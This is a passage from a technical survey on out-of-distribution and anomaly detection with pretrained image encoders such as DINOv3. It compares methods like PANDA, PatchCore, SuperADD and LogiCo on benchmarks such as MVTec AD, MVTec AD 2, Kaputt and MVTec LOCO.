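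Barkley and colleagues' results count against a simple reading of the 1/√d argument. The small DINOv3 encoder outputs 384 numbers and the large one 1,024. If the features behaved as in the derivation, the small encoder's AUROC of 0.714 on SSB-hard would correspond to a shift of about 4.8 standard deviations. The same shift in 1,024 dimensions would lower the AUROC to 0.64. The large encoder's AUROC was actually 0.865, which would require a shift of about 8.5 standard deviations.

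The calculation is only a rough illustration, because pictures from 200 classes do not form one Gaussian cloud. But Barkley and colleagues observed the same pattern when they compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. With larger encoders, the scores of the familiar pictures spread out more, but the unfamiliar pictures moved outward even further. The larger encoders had evidently added features that respond to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, as in the example where every feature shifts a little.

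ReSCOPED also worked without being adjusted for each foreign dataset. Its one important setting is the amount of noise at which it examines the vectors. Barkley and colleagues chose this amount once, in a test comparing house numbers with faces, and used it in all their experiments. Neighbouring values worked about as well across image and language models. A detector can therefore do well on many datasets without anyone selecting directions for each one, although a suitable selection might still improve it.

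Size is probably not the main reason for the progress. The ViT-G/14 encoder that gave Li and colleagues disappointing results is larger than any DINOv3 encoder in the other study. Barkley and colleagues also compared three generations of DINO at the same size, using the Mahalanobis score with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Encoder (all ViT-B) | AUROC for house numbers | AUROC for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
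| First DINO | 0.761 | 0.895 |
| DINOv2 | 0.829 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3 | 0.990 | 0.923 |

All three encoders output 768 numbers, so the differences come from their training methods and data. DINOv3 was far better than its predecessors at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar, but worse than DINOv2 at detecting CIFAR-100 images.

Pretraining data can improve a model's score on a detection test without helping it detect truly new objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found a sudden jump in the detection of ImageNet-OOD images among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the collection those images come from. These models had already learned features for the supposedly unknown classes. The same caveat applies to Barkley and colleagues' tests, which are better evidence that DINOv3 would detect a parakeet among feeder birds than that it would detect a rare beak disease.

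The objection about missing features still holds, because an encoder's features can't be used to detect a difference they don't represent. Broad training has made such differences rarer, though. The objection about irrelevant features also holds in principle, since familiar data alone isn't enough to determine which directions will matter, but irrelevant features did less harm in these tests as encoders improved.

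The confusion between label uncertainty and unfamiliarity comes from the score, so a better encoder can only make it less frequent. On ImageNet-OOD, a threshold on the highest class probability missed 83.2% of unfamiliar images with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2. Barkley and colleagues' detectors avoid this confusion because they don't use class probabilities.

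## Anomaly detection with pretrained representations

The nature reserve might also want to detect anomalies, such as birds with deformed beaks, using photographs of healthy birds as its normal examples. With pretrained encoders, a very simple method nearly solves the older tests of this task, but several newer tests are still hard.

### The two-stage recipe

*PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) used an unmodified ImageNet encoder to compute vectors for the normal pictures, then scored each new picture by its average distance to the k nearest of them. This is almost the same as the nearest-neighbour score for unfamiliar inputs, which uses only the k-th distance.

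Earlier methods mostly learned their features from the normal pictures alone, and there are often too few of them. In one test in *PANDA*, with about 30 normal photographs per bird species, the pretrained encoder averaged an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.644 for the best of three methods trained on the normal photographs. The encoder also scored higher on aerial images, 0.930 to 0.733, although they look very different from most ImageNet pictures.

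These tests treat one class of a labelled dataset as normal and the rest as anomalies, repeat for every class, and average the results. By 2022, the method had almost solved the CIFAR-10 version. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.971 with the first DINO encoder and 0.984 after training the encoder further on the normal pictures.

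### PatchCore and small defects

Anomaly detection can miss a small defect when it represents a whole picture with one vector. Suppose a photograph of a bird is divided into 100 patches. The distance to the nearest normal patch is 0.1 for 99 of them and 0.9 for the one that shows a deformed beak. The average distance is 0.108, hardly more than for a healthy bird, but the largest is 0.9.

PatchCore, a widely used method, therefore works with patches:

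1. Compute a vector for every patch of every normal picture, using intermediate layers of the encoder.
2. Remove near-duplicates and store the remaining vectors in a memory bank.
3. For each patch of a new picture, find the distance to the nearest stored vector.
4. Use the largest of these distances as the score for the whole picture.

Mapping the distances also shows where the defect is. On MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of industrial products and materials, PatchCore separates defective from normal pictures with an AUROC of 0.991. However, one unusual but harmless patch, such as a leaf behind the bird, can raise the score of the whole picture.

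### What failed in 2022

Reiss and colleagues also showed in 2022 that the recipe worked much less well outside the usual tests. In one test based on MS-COCO, normal scenes contained vehicles but no bicycles, and a scene was anomalous if it contained a bicycle. DINO averaged an AUROC of only 0.615 over ten such tests. A bicycle may fill a small part of a street scene, so the scene's vector mostly reflects everything else. Cropping the pictures to single objects raised the AUROC to 0.734, which suggests that the background caused only part of the problem.

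Anomalies were also harder to detect when the normal examples were more varied. On the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs, DINO's AUROC was 0.939 when one species was normal, but 0.745 when one species was anomalous and the others were normal. With many normal species, an anomalous bird is more likely to resemble at least one of them.

Masked autoencoders failed for another reason. These encoders learn by reconstructing hidden patches of a picture, which favours features that capture local colour and texture. A picture's nearest neighbours therefore tend to have similar colours but show different objects. On CIFAR-10, a masked autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.971 for DINO. Further training with labels can correct this in ordinary classification, but an anomaly detector has no labelled anomalies to learn from.

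This weakness remains, though the gap on MVTec AD is small. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) trains a detector on top of various encoders and reports its lowest AUROC, 0.953, with a masked autoencoder. The detector reaches 0.9985 with the large version of DINOv3.

Learned features also gave no gain on tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements. Over 31 datasets, nearest-neighbour scoring had an average AUROC of 0.902 on the original numbers and at most 0.894 on features learned by either of two neural methods. Photographs of different subjects share regularities, such as edges and textures, that an encoder can learn once and reuse, but a table of blood tests and a table of card payments have no such common structure. Reiss and colleagues conclude that learning useful features for a table requires some prior knowledge of that dataset.

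### Two firms that need different detectors

Even a representation that captures everything in a picture may not suit every user. Reiss and colleagues describe two firms that look for anomalies in cars, one for new car models and the other for unusual driving. The anomalies that one firm wants to find are false alarms for the other.

Suppose the representation has two coordinates, one for the model and one for the driving, and typical traffic lies near (0, 0).

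| Car | Vector | Squared distance from typical traffic | Wanted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, driven normally | (3, 0) | 9 | The firm looking for new models |
| Common model, swerving | (0, 3) | 9 | The firm looking for odd driving |

The detector gives both cars the same score. Dropping the driving coordinate would help the firm looking for new models but leave the other unable to find anything. If both firms start from the same footage of normal traffic, nothing in that footage shows which coordinate to drop. Reiss and colleagues say that without further guidance, the right representation is "unidentifiable".

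It would help a little if the firm interested in driving included footage of many car models among its normal examples, because a new car model would then stand out less. One encoder could also serve both firms if each selected the features it needs, but as in the no-free-lunch argument, this requires prior knowledge of the task. In one earlier method, that knowledge comes from labels for the attribute to ignore, here the car model, which are used to learn a representation that excludes it, but such labels are often unavailable.

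### Harder industrial tests

MVTec AD no longer separates good methods from each other. *SubspaceAD* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 for two methods that train no network at all. The choice of encoder matters more when normal examples are scarce. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares encoders with only one normal picture per product:

| Encoder | AUROC on MVTec AD |
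|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.961 |
| DINOv2 | 0.952 |
| SigLIP (image-text) | 0.878 |
| CLIP (image-text) | 0.790 |

The image-text encoders may do worse because captions rarely mention scratches or dents. Newer and larger encoders are not always better. In *ReFP-AD* (2026), replacing the largest DINOv2 encoder with the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 lowered the AUROC from 0.986 to 0.982. *SubspaceAD* also found no improvement from this DINOv3 encoder.

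Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 pictures of eight products. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, trained INP-Former, which uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, on both datasets. Its AUROC was 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.634 on the public test pictures of MVTec AD 2. They shrank the pictures to 392 pixels across, which may have erased some of the smallest defects, so the encoder may not account for the whole drop.

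The best results on MVTec AD 2 come from methods that examine the pictures in more detail. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) combines a PatchCore-style memory bank with DINOv3 and processes each picture in overlapping squares. It builds on *SuperAD* (2025), which used DINOv2. The table gives the F1 score for marking defective pixels, which is high only if a method marks most of the defective pixels and few others.

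| Method | F1, same lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| SuperAD | 0.478 | 0.432 |
| SuperADD | 0.574 | 0.544 |

PatchCore's distances are more useful than its F1 score suggests. F1 depends on a single threshold, while AU-PRO averages, over many thresholds, the share of each defect that a method finds. *SuperAD* reports an AU-PRO of 0.538 for PatchCore on this dataset, so a poor threshold probably explains much of the low F1.

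DINOv3 accounts for only part of the gain from SuperAD to SuperADD. Roming and colleagues also changed the memory bank, varied the brightness of the training images, and introduced new rules for setting thresholds and cleaning up the maps. SuperADD still often fails to detect very thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing parts such as the contents of an empty vial. Its F1 on metal cans was 0.116, and only 0.004 under mixed lighting.

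### Products in any position

Normal products in a factory usually look much alike. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) instead tests detectors on warehouse goods, using 238,421 pictures of 48,376 items lying in random positions. A detector gets at most three reference pictures of each item.

| Method | Labelled training pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | None | 0.547 |
| CLIP | None | 0.561 |
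| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown five defects | None | 0.570 |
| Vision Transformer | Full training set | 0.943 |
| Vision Transformer | Reduced set, 1% of it defective | 0.744 |

The methods without labelled training pictures were barely better than chance. Those that compared an item with its reference pictures often reacted to a new pose, a different background or changed packaging. The MS-COCO scenes caused a similar problem in 2022, because there too the differences between normal pictures were larger than the change made by the anomaly. However, PatchCore used an old ResNet-50 encoder here, and the version of Claude dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about DINOv3 or current image-text models.

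The trained classifier shows that the pictures contain enough information to find most defects. But it needed thousands of labelled defects, which few users have.

### When every part looks normal

Some anomalies, called logical anomalies, consist of normal parts in the wrong combination, unlike structural anomalies such as scratches. Suppose a packed breakfast should contain one peach and two oranges, but contains three oranges. Every patch looks like one from a normal breakfast, so PatchCore does not detect the anomaly. *EviRef* (2026) explains that the usual detectors assume an anomaly changes the appearance of some local region.

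MVTec LOCO tests both kinds of anomaly, with 3,644 images in five categories. The table shows AUROCs from *LogiCo* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2026). The last three methods are designed for logical anomalies.

| Method | MVTec AD | MVTec LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.991 | 0.756 |
| INP-Former | 0.995 | 0.793 |
| Dinomaly | 0.996 | 0.834 |
| CSAD | 0.958 | 0.929 |
| SALAD | 0.972 | 0.932 |
| LogiCo | 0.996 | 0.963 |

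LogiCo relies on the user to name the product's parts, for example "peach" and "orange". DINOv3 with a matching text encoder then assigns each image patch to one of these parts. During training, the method deletes, replaces or duplicates parts in the resulting map, and a network learns to restore the normal arrangement. A second network checks for surface damage, and a third checks the number of parts. At test time, LogiCo uses the highest of the three scores at each point.

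Other methods supply the knowledge as explicit rules. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes one, LogSAD, whose developers based its rules on proposals from the language model GPT-4V.

Checks for logical anomalies can worsen detection where they are not needed. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD with only its structural checks and 0.784 with all of its checks. LogiCo avoids this loss, so one system can handle both logical and structural anomalies, but someone still has to name the parts of each product.

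### Adapting an encoder to the normal pictures

A user without such knowledge can still adapt the encoder to the normal pictures. In *PANDA*, Reiss and colleagues do this by pulling the vectors of the normal pictures towards their original average c. If ψ(x) is the adapted vector, training minimizes

L = Σₓ ‖ψ(x) − c‖².

Suppose the average distance from c falls from 4 to 1 for normal pictures and from 6 to 3 for anomalies. Anomalies are now three times as far from c as normal pictures, up from one and a half times, so they are easier to detect even though they have moved closer to c. If training continues, the encoder can reduce the loss to zero by mapping every picture to c. This failure, known as collapse, makes normal pictures and anomalies indistinguishable.

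*PANDA* tests three ways to avoid this:

- **Fixed stopping:** Stop after a set number of training steps.
- **Stopping per picture:** Save the encoder at intervals. For each new picture, divide its squared distance from c by the average for normal pictures under the same saved encoder, and use the largest ratio as the score.
- **Elastic weights:** Penalize changes to the weights that mattered most in the original training. This adds (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)² to the loss, where θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight θᵢ, Fᵢ measures its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

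| Dataset | No adaptation | Fixed stopping | Stopping per picture | Elastic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Aerial images | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.943 |

Stopping training at a fixed point made anomaly detection worse on cats and dogs, where some classes collapsed early. A user with only normal images would not notice the drop in performance, because measuring it requires anomalous images.

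Adaptation also needs enough normal pictures. Reiss and colleagues found that MVTec AD, which has about 240 per product, was too small for adaptation to help much. On the MS-COCO scenes, *PANDA* had an AUROC of 0.615, the same as DINO without adaptation. Adaptation pulls the vectors of street scenes closer together, which helps little if those vectors barely reflect the bicycle.

### Pretraining on anomalies

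Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *ADPretrain* that ordinary pretraining is poorly suited to anomaly detection because it never distinguishes normal from abnormal. They train a small network on top of a frozen encoder, using 151,050 industrial images, about a third of which show defects. The same network works on other products without further training.

Its input is not the patch vector x itself but the residual

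r = x − x\*,

where x\* is the most similar patch vector from eight normal pictures of the same product. Training makes the outputs for normal patches short and those for defective patches long, and also separates their directions. Subtracting x\* removes much of what is specific to the product, which should help the network transfer.

The table shows PatchCore's AUROC before and after this change. VisA contains images of 12 kinds of products, and MPDD contains images of metal parts. ImageBind is an encoder trained on several types of data, including images and sound.

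| Encoder | MVTec AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Base | 0.929 → 0.983 | 0.812 → 0.925 | 0.805 → 0.906 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.955 → 0.990 | 0.828 → 0.929 | 0.894 → 0.924 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.976 → 0.990 | 0.851 → 0.915 | 0.936 → 0.907 |
| ImageBind | 0.985 → 0.989 | 0.914 → 0.948 | 0.926 → 0.948 |

The gains are mostly large where the original features did poorly, but DINOv2-Large got worse on MPDD. Part of the improvement comes from the subtraction rather than from training on anomalies. In a separate test with ImageBind on VisA, AUROC was 0.916 with the original features, 0.929 with untrained residuals and 0.946 with the full method.

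Another advantage, according to Yao and colleagues, is that the length of their vectors can serve as an anomaly score by itself. In the same test, this score had an AUROC of 0.492 with the original vectors and 0.942 with theirs. But the length of an untrained residual, which is the distance to the nearest normal patch, as in the two-stage recipe, already scored 0.913.

Training the whole encoder on the anomalies instead of freezing it lowered PatchCore's AUROC in this test from 0.946 to 0.784. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to damage to the encoder's general abilities and call for larger anomaly datasets.

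The method was not tested on MVTec AD 2 or MVTec LOCO. It would probably help little with logical anomalies such as an extra orange, whose patches closely match normal patches and leave only small residuals.

### Adding features and examples of anomalies

Another remedy is to add information that the encoder lacks. Sivaprasad and Fritz's novelty score measures how much of a picture the network does not account for. For scans of three-dimensional objects, Reiss and colleagues reported in 2022 that hand-designed descriptions of surface shape, which stay the same when the object rotates, worked better than learned features. These descriptions alone detected defective objects with an AUROC of 0.753, and combining them with features of the colour image raised it to 0.865.

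A user who can guess what the anomalies will look like can also train on similar pictures. *PANDA* tests this form of outlier exposure with a large collection of small everyday images as stand-in anomalies. On CIFAR-10, whose anomalies are also small everyday images, adaptation to normal pictures alone gave an AUROC of 0.962, and adding the stand-ins raised it to 0.989. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, adding them lowered the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.918. Reiss and colleagues explain that a network can separate greyscale clothing from the stand-in pictures by colour alone, which does not help distinguish a shirt from a shoe.
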